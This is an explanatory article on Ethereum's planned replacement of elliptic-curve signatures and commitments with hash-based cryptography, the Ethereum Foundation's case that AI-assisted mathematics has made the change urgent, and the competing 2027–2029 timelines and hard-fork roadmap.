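# Ethereum's post-quantum, post-AI upgrade and the claim that it is harder than the Merge

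## How Ethereum uses cryptography today

On 23 November 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that funds and coordinates much of the research behind the Ethereum blockchain, made replacing the network's elliptic-curve cryptography with hash-based cryptography its highest priority, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). In its own post, *PQAI #0* (short for "post-quantum, post-AI"), the Foundation called the upgrade harder than the Merge, Ethereum's September 2022 switch to its current way of agreeing on transactions, and warned that there was less time for it.

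### Nodes, accounts and validators

Ethereum is a public ledger of who owns what, together with programs, called smart contracts, that can hold and move money under rules written in code. Its currency is ether. Many separate computers, called nodes, hold copies of the ledger, and no company is in charge of keeping it. Each node runs Ethereum's software, passes transactions on to other nodes and rejects any that break the rules. Transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, which links them in a chain.

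An ordinary account has a pair of keys. The private key is a very large random number that the owner's wallet software keeps secret. The wallet computes the public key from it, and the account's address is a short fingerprint of that public key. Nodes have no bank or identity document to check, so a valid signature is their only evidence that the owner ordered a payment, and anyone who can produce one can spend the money.

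The network still has to agree on which transactions count and in what order. Before the Merge, computers settled this by competing at heavy calculation (proof of work). Since then, validators have settled it by voting (proof of stake). Each validator locks up at least 32 ether as a deposit and signs votes on which blocks are valid. If a validator cheats, for instance by signing two contradictory votes, the protocol can destroy some or all of the deposit.

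The Ethereum documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes how proof of stake divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots making up an epoch of 6.4 minutes. In each slot, the protocol picks one validator to propose a block and a committee of others to vote on it. These votes are called attestations. The protocol divides the validators among the committees so that each validator votes once per epoch. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators. If it had 640,000, the network would have to carry 20,000 signed votes every 12 seconds. Much of the difficulty in changing Ethereum's cryptography comes from that load.

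### One transaction, from the wallet to a final block

When a user sends one ether to a friend, her wallet writes a transaction stating the recipient, the amount and the tip she will pay to have it included. The wallet computes a fingerprint of the transaction with the hash function Keccak-256, signs the fingerprint with ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), and sends the transaction and signature to a node. The transaction does not name its sender, so the node works out her public key from the signature and hashes that key to get her address. It then checks that the address holds enough ether. If the checks pass, the node adds the transaction to its waiting list and passes it on to other nodes, which repeat the checks.

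The validator whose turn it is to propose a block then collects transactions from the waiting list, runs them to see how balances change, and packs them into the block. The proposer signs the block using BLS, a signature scheme named after the cryptographers Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. BLS signatures also help choose proposers. According to *Block proposal*, another page of the documentation, each proposer signs the current epoch number, and the protocol mixes a hash from each proposer into a running random value that selects later proposers.

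Other nodes receive the block, check its signature and rerun every transaction to see whether they get the same result. The validators on the committee sign their attestations, also with BLS. Ethereum uses BLS here because thousands of signatures on the same vote can be combined into a single 96-byte signature, and checking it takes little more computation than checking the signature on one vote.

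Her payment is now in the chain but not yet final. The first block of each epoch serves as a checkpoint. A checkpoint is "justified" once validators with two-thirds of all the locked-up ether have voted for it. When the next checkpoint is also justified, the earlier one becomes final, along with everything before it. A payment made mid-epoch becomes final in two to three epochs, or roughly 13 to 19 minutes. To reverse it after that, an attacker would have to sacrifice at least a third of all the locked-up ether.

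Many payments reach the ledger through rollups, which are networks that process transactions elsewhere and record their data on Ethereum in large temporary packages called blobs. Each blob comes with a KZG commitment (named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg), a short value that binds the publisher to the blob's contents and lets nodes confirm that the data is available without each downloading all of it.

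### The problem that ECDSA, BLS and KZG share

All three schemes work with points on an elliptic curve, which can be treated here as a very large but finite set of points with a rule for "adding" any two of them to get another. If G is a fixed public point, kG is the sum of k copies of G. In ECDSA the private key is the number k and the public key is the point K = kG.

Computing K from k is quick because repeated doubling reaches large multiples of G in few steps. To reach 100G, one doubles G six times to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on up to 64G, then adds 64G + 32G + 4G. Even when k has 256 binary digits, a few hundred such operations are enough. Recovering k from K is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. For curves of the size Ethereum uses, the best known general methods on an ordinary computer need about 2^128 steps, a number with 39 digits. Nobody has proved that no faster method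 exists, so the scheme's security rests on decades of failed attempts to find one.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer solve the problem efficiently, but nobody has built such a machine. The algorithm exploits the regular structure that the addition rule gives to the points. Its running time grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so longer keys would not help much. Doubling the length might make the attack about eight times slower, whereas it would square the work for an ordinary computer.

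If the problem became easy, a forger could compute an account's private key from its public key and sign transfers out of the account. Nodes could not detect the forgery because the signature would be mathematically valid. The forger would first need to see the public key. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* points out that an account that has only received ether reveals only its address, which is a hash of the key, and that the first outgoing transaction reveals the key itself. Validators' public keys are on record from the start, and a forger could propose blocks and vote in their names. KZG depends on a number that nobody is supposed to know, hidden in a set of published curve points. Someone who recovered it could make a commitment pass verification for data that it does not match.

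*Post-Quantum Ethereum*, by the Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team, describes the expected harm from a quantum attack as stolen funds and impersonation, not the rewriting of finalized history. It ranks ordinary accounts as the greatest concern, followed by the keys that exchanges and similar services use to move money, the keys that control application upgrades, and finally validators' keys. The ranking mostly reflects where the money is. Validator keys do not directly hold assets, but every account on the network depends on the votes they sign.

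"Harvest now, decrypt later" means recording encrypted data today to read it once a quantum computer exists. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* applies the phrase to public keys already visible on the chain. The Ethereum Foundation's team considers this a misunderstanding, and its reasoning seems right. A recorded signature doesn't let anyone steal retroactively. The danger begins only when someone can use the exposed key to sign something new, so an owner who has retired the old key by then is safe. The practice does threaten secrets, however. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* points out that protocol changes can at least partly repair the damage from forged signatures, but nothing can take back a message that an eavesdropper has already copied.

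In a February 2026 post that ForkLog reproduced, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin listed zero-knowledge proofs in applications as a fourth quantum-vulnerable part of the network, alongside ECDSA, BLS and KZG. These proofs show that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check them without repeating the computation or seeing its private inputs. Rollups use them to prove to Ethereum that their records are correct. Many popular kinds rely on elliptic curves, so someone who could break the curves could forge a proof of a false result. Another family, STARKs, relies on hash functions, and several rollups already use it. Nodes also identify themselves to one another with keys on the same elliptic curve that accounts use, according to *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum.

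### Hash functions, and a signature made from nothing else

A hash function turns data of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA2-256, for example, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" produces a fingerprint that begins 185f8db3 and bears no resemblance to the first. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Ethereum already relies on such functions throughout. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that it uses Keccak-256 for addresses and for the record of balances, alongside SHA2-256.

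Shor's algorithm doesn't work on hash functions, because they are designed to scramble their input and leave no regular structure like the addition rule on a curve. A quantum computer can still search for an input that gives a particular fingerprint, but its advantage there is smaller. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, searches N possibilities in about √N steps. For a 256-bit fingerprint, that reduces the work of running the function backwards from 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still infeasible. The steps must also run in sequence, so a hundred quantum computers would finish only ten times sooner than one. Doubling the length of the fingerprint restores the original level of security. Hash functions are therefore described as weakened but not broken, though this accounts only for the quantum algorithms found so far.

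A hash function has no private or public key, so it is less obvious that it can be used to sign anything. Leslie Lamport showed how in the 1970s. Suppose Alice must announce a single bit tomorrow, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and wants everyone to be sure the answer is hers.

1. Today she picks two long random numbers, a and b, and keeps both secret.
2. She publishes their fingerprints, H(a) and H(b), and declares that a stands for "no" and b for "yes". The two fingerprints are her public key.
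3. Tomorrow, to sign "yes", she reveals b. Anyone can hash b and see that the result matches the H(b) she published.

To forge a "no", someone would have to find a number that hashes to H(a), which means reversing the hash function rather than breaking elliptic-curve cryptography.

Alice can safely use the key only once. If she later signs "no" with the same pair, both secrets are public and anybody can sign either answer. The signatures are also large. To sign a real message, she would hash it to 256 bits and sign each bit with its own pair of secrets, revealing 256 numbers of 32 bytes each. The signature is therefore 8,192 bytes, compared with about 64 for ECDSA.

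Cryptographers have eased both problems. Alice can prepare a million one-time keys in advance, hash them together in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single fingerprint remains, which serves as her lasting public key. Each signature includes about twenty extra hashes to show that its one-time key was used to compute that fingerprint. XMSS, the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme, works similarly, with a more compact one-time signature. The scheme planned for Ethereum's validators, leanXMSS, descends from XMSS and has signatures of roughly 3,000 bytes. These signatures can't be added together as BLS signatures can, so developers are also building leanVM, a program meant to compress many of them into one proof.

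Some other kinds of post-quantum signature are much smaller than hash-based ones. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, also on the research forum, argues against lattice-based schemes, the most prominent alternative, on the grounds that secure parameters are hard to choose and that the security proofs often use techniques that may not hold against quantum computers. Hash-based signatures would rely on an assumption Ethereum already makes, that its hash functions are secure.

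### How the rules change

A person can switch wallets on their own, but the validators' signature scheme is part of the protocol. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) states that the scheme can change only through a hard fork. A hard fork is a rule change that every node must install by a set time. Nodes that do not install it stop agreeing with the rest of the network.

A change starts as an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, or EIP, a specification that anyone may submit. Its backers present it on the All Core Developers calls, which are public video meetings held every Thursday. The calls alternate between the part of the software that runs transactions and the part that handles validators. Nixo Rokish, who leads the Foundation's protocol support team, counted an average of 98 people per call, and 567 different people in a little under a year. Participants work towards rough agreement,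 without a vote, on one or two main features for the next fork and then on smaller ones. A feature can still be dropped late if it delays the rest.

After a change is agreed on a call, each client team on the affected side has to implement it. Clients are the programs that nodes run, and independent teams write them in six programming languages so that a bug in one does not bring down the network. The teams first try the change on devnets, short-lived test networks with no real money on them, and a bad result there can send a proposal back to research. Rokish's *Ethereum core governance explained* gives the usual timetable once the teams consider a fork stable: 30 days of security audits and bug bounties, at least 14 days on each public testnet, where application developers can try their own programs, and at least 30 more days before the fork reaches mainnet, the real network. These steps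 take at least 74 days, even with a single testnet.

The Foundation has a good deal of influence over this process. About 60 of its researchers and engineers helped set its priorities for the coming forks, and it published grades for every proposal competing for a place in the next fork to be planned. But it can only propose changes. According to *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, client developers can decline to write a change, node operators can decline to install it, and users can switch to another network. In 2016, after a thief drained more than 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called the DAO, most of the community adopted a fork that returned the money. A minority refused, and its chain still runs as Ethereum Classic.

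Rokish describes a milder case in which outsiders pushed the Foundation to act. In 2024 Eric Connor, who ran validators, and Mariano Conti, a former application developer, began a campaign to raise the limit on how much computation fits in a block. The Foundation and the client teams had other priorities, but validators set that limit, and so many came to support the increase that the Foundation had to move staff onto checking that it was safe. New cryptography requires the client teams to write it and the node operators to install it together, so validators can't adopt it one at a time. When the Foundation made its announcement, Basis Desk reported that the remaining All Core Developers calls of 2026 would discuss which other features could wait.

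## The Foundation's case: AI may threaten elliptic curves before quantum computers do

For most of 2026, the Foundation's main reason for replacing elliptic curves was the prospect of a quantum computer. AI became the main reason only on 23 November, when Kev Wedderburn wrote in *PQAI #0* that it was the more urgent risk. By then the Foundation had been working for years on the replacement, cryptography built from hash functions.

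### How the position hardened during 2026

Justin Drake, a Foundation researcher, traces the effort to a 2019 conference talk on making Ethereum secure against quantum computers. According to ForkLog, on 23 January 2026 Drake announced a team for this work led by the cryptographic engineer Thomas Coratger, and said that timelines were accelerating. The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026) describes two Foundation funding efforts, a $1 million prize for work on strengthening Poseidon, a hash function used in zero-knowledge proofs, and a separate $1 million program on a mathematical problem related to the security of hash-based proofs.

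DL News suggested that Vitalik Buterin's fears might explain the decision. In November 2025, he had warned that quantum computers could break Ethereum's cryptography before the 2028 US presidential election. Many others thought Q-day, when a quantum computer can break the curves now in use, was a decade away.

The Foundation's own estimate fell between the two. On 24 March it opened a website for its post-quantum research and projected that the core protocol upgrades could be complete by 2029, as Bartek (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation Sets 2029 Target for L1 Quantum Upgrade*. The Foundation wrote on the site that it did not believe a sufficiently powerful quantum computer was imminent, and it treated the early to mid 2030s as likely. It wanted to start anyway because moving a decentralized network to new cryptography takes years, but it also warned that rushed cryptography brings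 its own risks.

In the same month, Google lowered its estimate of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. According to *A more secure Ethereum*, a page on Ethereum's website, Google estimated that breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 1,200 logical qubits, which are reliable qubits built from many error-prone physical ones. The estimate for physical qubits changed more, falling about 20-fold to under 500,000. Nobody has built a machine of that size, but forecasts of Q-day have to account for both improving hardware and a falling requirement.

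By 7 September the Ethereum Foundation was telling developers to plan for Q-day as early as 2030. It called this "a deliberately aggressive assumption" and acknowledged that most credible estimates were later, some much later, and that Q-day might never come. It still set itself a deadline of the end of 2029, to stay fixed at least until January 2027, when outside experts would help it reassess quantum progress. The Foundation's post does not mention AI as a danger to cryptography.

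Eleven weeks later, AI was at the top of the list. Buterin had raised the subject in a post on X on 8 October, which Ishtiaque (2026) summarized in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. Buterin thought AI-assisted mathematics could uncover weaknesses in both conventional and quantum-resistant cryptography, and he was particularly worried about lattice-based schemes. He also told holders not to rush to move their funds. In mid-November Ethlabs, a separate group working on Ethereum's protocol, made a similar argument in a proposal called pqai27. According to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority*, Ethlabs argued that defenses aimed at quantum computers would cover only part of the risk.

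Researchers and client developers also discussed the matter at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, in Mumbai and agreed to speed up the work. *PQAI #0* followed. According to Basis Desk, which uses AI to write its articles from primary sources, the Foundation changed its mind partly because AI models were finding vulnerabilities in software already in use and AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither development involved quantum computers. The Foundation had planned to revisit its quantum forecast in January but changed its priorities without waiting.

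### New mathematics and bugs in code

Those two developments point to different dangers. AI could find new mathematics that makes the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem easier to solve, or it could find bugs in the software that runs Ethereum. New cryptography directly addresses only the first danger.

If someone discovered a fast way to recover private keys from public keys on an ordinary computer, they could forge valid signatures even if the software had no flaws. Ethereum would have to stop relying on the elliptic curve.

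Even if the mathematics is sound, the code that checks signatures may have a bug that makes it accept invalid ones, which would let an attacker forge signatures without a private key. Replacing ECDSA with a hash-based scheme would remove that bug along with the old code, but it would also add a great deal of new code that fewer people have read and that may have its own bugs. Developers can guard against such bugs with audits, testing and formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Drake has said that each implementation in the upgrade will be formally verified from end to end, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*.

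The upgrade would therefore remove the danger to the curves but probably increase the danger from bugs, at least for a time. The Foundation seems to accept this, since it enlarged its security team in the same announcement.

### Why hash functions look like the safer bet

A new mathematical attack needs some structure to exploit, and elliptic curves have plenty. Anyone who has the points aG and bG can add them to get (a + b)G without knowing a or b. BLS signature aggregation and KZG commitments both depend on this property, so designers cannot remove it without losing the features that led Ethereum to choose curves.

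Hash functions have no comparable rule. They scramble the input over many rounds (64 in SHA2-256, 24 in Keccak-256), so the fingerprints of a and b give no useful information about the fingerprint of a + b. Drake groups elliptic curves, lattices and isogenies (maps between elliptic curves) as algebraic cryptography, and considers all of it particularly vulnerable to advances in AI.

An algebraic scheme can fail suddenly even without AI. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an isogeny scheme that had survived several rounds of the US government's competition to choose post-quantum standards. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, using mathematics that included a theorem from 1997. Still, the problem behind SIKE was only about a decade old, and people have studied the discrete logarithm problem on ordinary curves for four times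 as long.

A milder example came on 30 November, seven weeks after Buterin's warning, when Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against cryptographic standards meant to replace today's. According to EconoTimes, the result would make the work needed to attack one group of structured lattice schemes grow quasi-polynomially with key size instead of exponentially. Two textbook functions, which are not Anthropic's figures, illustrate the difference. If an attack on a key of size n takes 2^n steps, increasing n from 512 to 1,024 multiplies the work by 2^512. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same increase raises the work from 2^81 to 2^100 steps, a factor of only about half a million, so longer keys would add much less security than designers had assumed.

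The lattice attack is not practical today. Drake was concerned that it could still damage confidence in the lattice standards, because cryptanalysts have historically reduced the computation that attacks like this one require. He also thought that earlier publication could have changed which schemes survived the US selection process. Switching to lattices would have protected Ethereum against Shor's algorithm but left it dependent on another kind of algebra. The Foundation's preference for hashes looks better founded after November than it did in January.

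Hash functions have only a relative advantage. Nobody has proved them secure, and researchers found practical collisions (two inputs with the same fingerprint) in MD5 in 2004 and in SHA-1 in 2017. But nobody has found a practical way to run either function backwards, which a thief would have to do to recover the secrets in a Lamport-style key. Ethereum also already uses hash functions for its addresses and records, so a break in them would be a disaster whatever signature scheme it chose.

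### What the Riemann proof shows

In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeros of a function that are tied to how regularly the prime numbers occur. The Foundation reasons that if AI can help settle a question that people had failed to answer for 167 years, then human experts' failure to break elliptic curves is weaker evidence than it used to be that the curves are safe.

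The proof itself does not let anyone break into an Ethereum account. Number theorists could already assume the hypothesis was true and work out what followed, and this produced no fast attack on elliptic curves. In the 1930s, Helmut Hasse proved the corresponding statement for the curves that cryptographers use, showing that an elliptic curve over a finite field of p elements has p + 1 points, give or take at most 2√p. Cryptographers already knew this result when they designed the schemes.

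Breaking a cipher also differs from proving a theorem. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis and had reason to hope for a proof, but a fast classical algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms may not exist, in which case no AI system will find one. Still, the Riemann proof is a reason to be less confident in the argument that someone would have found such an algorithm by now if it existed.

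### How much weaker a curve would have to become

Drake had earlier given 2027 to 2028 as the period of risk. On 2 December, EconoTimes reported his view that AI could expose non-quantum weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months. He ranked RSA, an older public-key system that Ethereum's accounts do not use, as the most likely major target, followed by systems based on discrete logarithms, including elliptic-curve cryptography. This is one researcher's judgment about where AI might succeed, and no published attack supports it.

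Drake's thresholds are more useful than his dates. Cryptographers measure security in bits, where n bits means the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. Drake puts Ethereum's curves at roughly 128 bits today. The speedups in the table follow from the number of bits.

| Remaining security | Speedup over today's best attack | Who could carry it out, in Drake's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | none | nobody |
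| 100 bits | about 270 million times | still beyond a nation-state |
| 80 bits | about 280 trillion times | possibly a nation-state |
| 60 bits | about 300 billion billion times | the owner of a large cluster of graphics processors |

On these numbers, a discovery that made the attack a million times faster would be a major mathematical result, but it would still leave a curve with about 108 bits of security, far beyond what anyone can break. But that discovery might lead to better ones, and nobody can say in advance how many steps it would take to get from 128 bits to 80.

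### The discoveries disclosed in December

On the same day as Drake's warning, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies described the concern as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

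Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the Americans the next day. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research of 30 November, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The agency, which has no AI model to sell, had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its statement was a second opinion on the same finding.

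Anthropic and OpenAI then identified themselves as the companies concerned, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, which means better code cannot fix them. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. They also say the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

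The companies do not name an algorithm. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they do not give the cost of an attack or the equipment it would need. The Rupture Brief points out that they also do not say whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. Ethereum's accounts use the same curve, so the same uncertainty applies to them. The statement does not show that Ethereum's curves are weaker than people thought, or that they are safe.

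The disclosure does confirm part of Wedderburn's forecast. When *PQAI #0* came out, the public case that AI could damage deployed cryptography rested largely on analogy with other mathematics. Twelve days later, two laboratories had announced mathematical weaknesses in cryptography people use every day, and a British official had called the discovery valid. The laboratories made their findings separately, so others may be able to make similar discoveries. The statement does not give a reason to prefer hashes as the replacement, however, because the NIST standards it describes as unaffected include lattice schemes.

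### The case for doubt

Nobody has published a break of any curve that Ethereum uses. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Johnson (2026) took a statement from OpenAI and Anthropic as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

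The lack of a break is some evidence of security because so many people have looked for one. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. During the 1990s, mathematicians found fast attacks on a few special families of curves, which designers have avoided since. Well-chosen curves remain unbroken, although the money in Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts gives thieves a strong incentive to break them.

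A sceptic can add that, because the algorithm in the December evidence is unnamed, outside cryptographers cannot check the weakness, estimate how far it might extend or judge how close it is to practical use. The phrase "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" covers many systems, and Ethereum may not depend on any of the affected ones.

The people warning about this threat also have interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI models, and a discovery like this helps advertise them. Drake and others at the Foundation had made post-quantum cryptography central to their plans for Ethereum by 2024, well before they gave AI as the reason to hurry. Some suspicion is healthy when people say a new danger requires a project they were already building. But the Foundation's original reason for choosing hashes limits that suspicion. It wanted to rely as little as possible on unproven mathematics,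 and that reason applies to AI as well as to quantum computers.

The investment firm a16z has made a more technical argument for patience, though only about quantum computers. As CryptoSlate describes it, "harvest now, decrypt later" puts less pressure on blockchains that mainly need signatures than on services that promise secrecy. The Foundation's team makes the same distinction but replies that the work is urgent anyway, because changing a signature scheme affects so much else.

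### Why the Foundation won't wait for proof

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple inequality for this disagreement. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secure, y the number of years a migration takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. There is trouble if

x + y > z.

As a16z argues, x is close to zero for Ethereum's signatures, but the migration still takes time, y. If replacing the curves takes three years and someone can break them in two, Ethereum is exposed for a year even though it has no old secrets to protect.

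Under the Foundation's earlier quantum estimates, a migration that finished at the end of 2029 would come before a Q-day in the early to mid 2030s, and just before the aggressive planning date of 2030. AI removes that margin because it makes z unknown. Outsiders get some warning of quantum computers because they can follow the number and quality of the qubits that companies announce, but a mathematical discovery can be completed in private before anyone outside hears of it. The two companies made their discoveries "in recent months", and the public learned of them in December.

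Drake has tried to estimate how much warning there would be. He said a serious disclosure could show that a break was possible while keeping the method secret. He put the gap between unreleased frontier models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about nine months, and thought networks could use this time to migrate before the method spread. But the Foundation's own schedule allows about three years, so if Ethereum began only after such a disclosure and kept to that schedule, it would be exposed for about 27 months. Developers would no doubt move faster in an emergency, and the Foundation is designing a reduced fallback for that purpose, but it has to finish that fallback before the emergency.

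Secrecy may not last even nine months. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They cite the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have brought their own switch to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their haste is informative because they know what the weaknesses are. The lesson for Ethereum is less clear, because companies that handle private data have to worry that traffic recorded now will be decrypted later, a risk that does not apply to signatures.

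According to *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, hard forks could undo some of the harm from forged signatures, but there would be significant ambiguity and difficulty in working out who did what. Once a thief has an owner's private key, both can produce valid signatures, and the ledger alone doesn't show which of them ordered a payment. Developers would have to choose which transactions to reverse after honest people had already relied on them to sell goods or make further payments.

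Officials have drawn a broader lesson from the discoveries. The British NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that the measure of readiness was now agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly when it fails. Ethereum can give its accounts some of this agility, but its validators' cryptography can change only through a hard fork. The Ethereum Foundation therefore wants to test and harden the replacement before putting it into use.

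None of this determines how fast the Foundation should move. On its own, the argument for acting before there is proof would justify almost any amount of haste against almost any conceivable threat, and haste delays features and introduces bugs. The Foundation intends to review its timeline in January 2027. Unless Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more before then, it will have to do so without public information on whether the weaknesses they found are related to elliptic curves.

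## Three proposed deadlines: 2027, 2028 and 2029

The Ethereum Foundation's published target is December 2029, Justin Drake hopes to finish by December 2028, and Ethlabs wants the most urgent work done in 2027. The dates are hard to compare because their backers mean different things by "ready". Ethlabs would leave some of the network's capacity for later, while the Foundation has planned a weaker fallback that could arrive well before its full upgrade.

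A lot of ether could still be at risk on any of these dates, because a hard fork can give account owners a quantum-safe way to sign, but they then have to start using it. *Ethereum apunta a diciembre de 2028 para su salto postcuántico* (Maldonado, 2026) treats the migration of wallets as separate from Drake's date. Ethlabs' goal is for every account to have a way to move, which is much easier than getting every owner to move.

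### December 2029, by way of five forks

The Ethereum Foundation's target covers the protocol's execution layer, which runs transactions; its consensus layer, where validators vote; and its data layer, which handles blobs. The Foundation points out that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft independently chose 2029 for their own migrations.

The best reason for taking three years is that a bad choice of validator cryptography would be hard to undo, since replacing it takes another hard fork. The Foundation therefore wants to hold back the consensus parts until the whole design is complete.

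Its route is in the Strawmap, a draft long-range schedule of hard forks. The 19 August 2026 version lists five forks after Glamsterdam, which developers are now testing. Only the first of the five has a proper name so far.

| Fork | Main contents | Contribution to quantum resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Hegotá | FOCIL (a rule against censorship) and Frame Transactions | Lets accounts adopt new signature schemes |
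| I* | Registry of validators' post-quantum keys; probably a redesign of consensus | Prepares validators for the switch |
| J* | Post-quantum "heartbeat" for consensus, leanDA sampling for data, leanSPHINCS signatures for transactions | Provides a fallback with reduced guarantees |
| K* | Mandatory proofs that blocks follow the rules | None directly |
| L* | Post-quantum attestations | Completes the upgrade |

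The Foundation calls Hegotá the fork that "decides whether the PQ forks happen on time", though it would not itself make Ethereum quantum-resistant. The same people must build Hegotá, I* and J*. Hegotá could also make a small start on the validators' side, through a proposal to begin retiring withdrawal credentials that still depend on vulnerable cryptography. These credentials determine who can withdraw a validator's deposit, and work on them can start before the rest of the design is ready.

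The key registry in I* comes early because nodes cannot check a vote signed with a key they have never seen. Hundreds of thousands of validators will each need to publish a new public key. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* describes validators registering their keys in one fork and starting to sign with them several forks later. The leading candidate for the main feature of I* is "decoupled consensus", which would separate producing blocks from finalizing them, as part of an effort to cut the time to finality from minutes to seconds.

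K* has a different purpose from the other forks. After K*, validators would check a short proof that someone else had run a block's transactions correctly, instead of rerunning them. That would be useful, but it would not replace the validators' signatures, so the Foundation may swap the main features of K* and L*. Post-quantum attestations would then arrive one fork earlier and mandatory proofs one fork later.

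Older documents describe different plans. The July Strawmap put full resistance in L* and had no fallback at J*. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* places Hegotá in the second half of 2026, but by September the Foundation expected client teams to begin implementing it only late in the year.

### The fallback at J*

The Foundation calls the J* stage "minimum viable post-quantum". It is a temporary safeguard meant to keep Ethereum operating if someone can break elliptic-curve cryptography before L* is ready.

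Suppose this happened a year after J*. Account owners who had switched to leanSPHINCS, a hash-based signature scheme, could still make payments that a thief could not forge. Blobs would have a replacement for their elliptic-curve commitments, and the heartbeat would keep the consensus layer running. But validators' ordinary attestations would not yet be post-quantum, so Ethereum would lack full economic finality, the guarantee that anyone who reversed a finalized payment would lose a huge deposit.

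The guarantee depends on identifying who cheated. With a stolen BLS key, a forger could sign two contradictory votes in an honest validator's name, and the protocol would punish that validator unless the fallback suspended the usual penalties. Someone selling a coffee for ether might accept the extra uncertainty, but an exchange that had just received a $50 million deposit probably would not. Researchers are still working out which guarantees would weaken, so it is too early to say how much normal business could continue.

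### December 2028: Drake's hope

Drake gave his date on 3 November, at the opening of Devcon in Mumbai. *Ethereum quantum-resistance target moved up to December 2028* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes him as hoping to "wrap up the full post-quantum and post-AI transition" by then, with 24 months for the three forks "after Glassnode". Drake almost certainly meant Glamsterdam, since Glassnode is a data company.

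Drake puts the period of danger from AI-assisted mathematics at 2027 to 2028, so an upgrade in December 2029 would come after it had ended. Even his own proposed date falls at the end of that period. He also expects the main tools to exist in time. In August he outlined a production-ready leanVM in 2027, followed by post-quantum deployments on all three layers in 2028.

However, three forks after Glamsterdam would take Ethereum only to J*, which is the fallback in the August Strawmap. To finish in three forks, developers would have to bring post-quantum attestations forward from L*. Otherwise, Drake is calling "full" what the Foundation considers partial. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake's Broader 2028 Hope* (2026) explains that his aim is also broader because it includes post-AI work, while the Foundation's 2029 target concerns only quantum resistance.

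Chowdhary described December 2028 as an aspiration with no formal standing, but that may have changed. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) quoted Drake as the source for reports that the Foundation had moved its target to mid-2028 and might go faster still. Ethlabs had written in November that the Foundation had already moved its target from 2029 to 2028. Neither account includes a new order of forks. The five-fork plan was designed for December 2029 and would need substantial changes to fit a date 18 months earlier.

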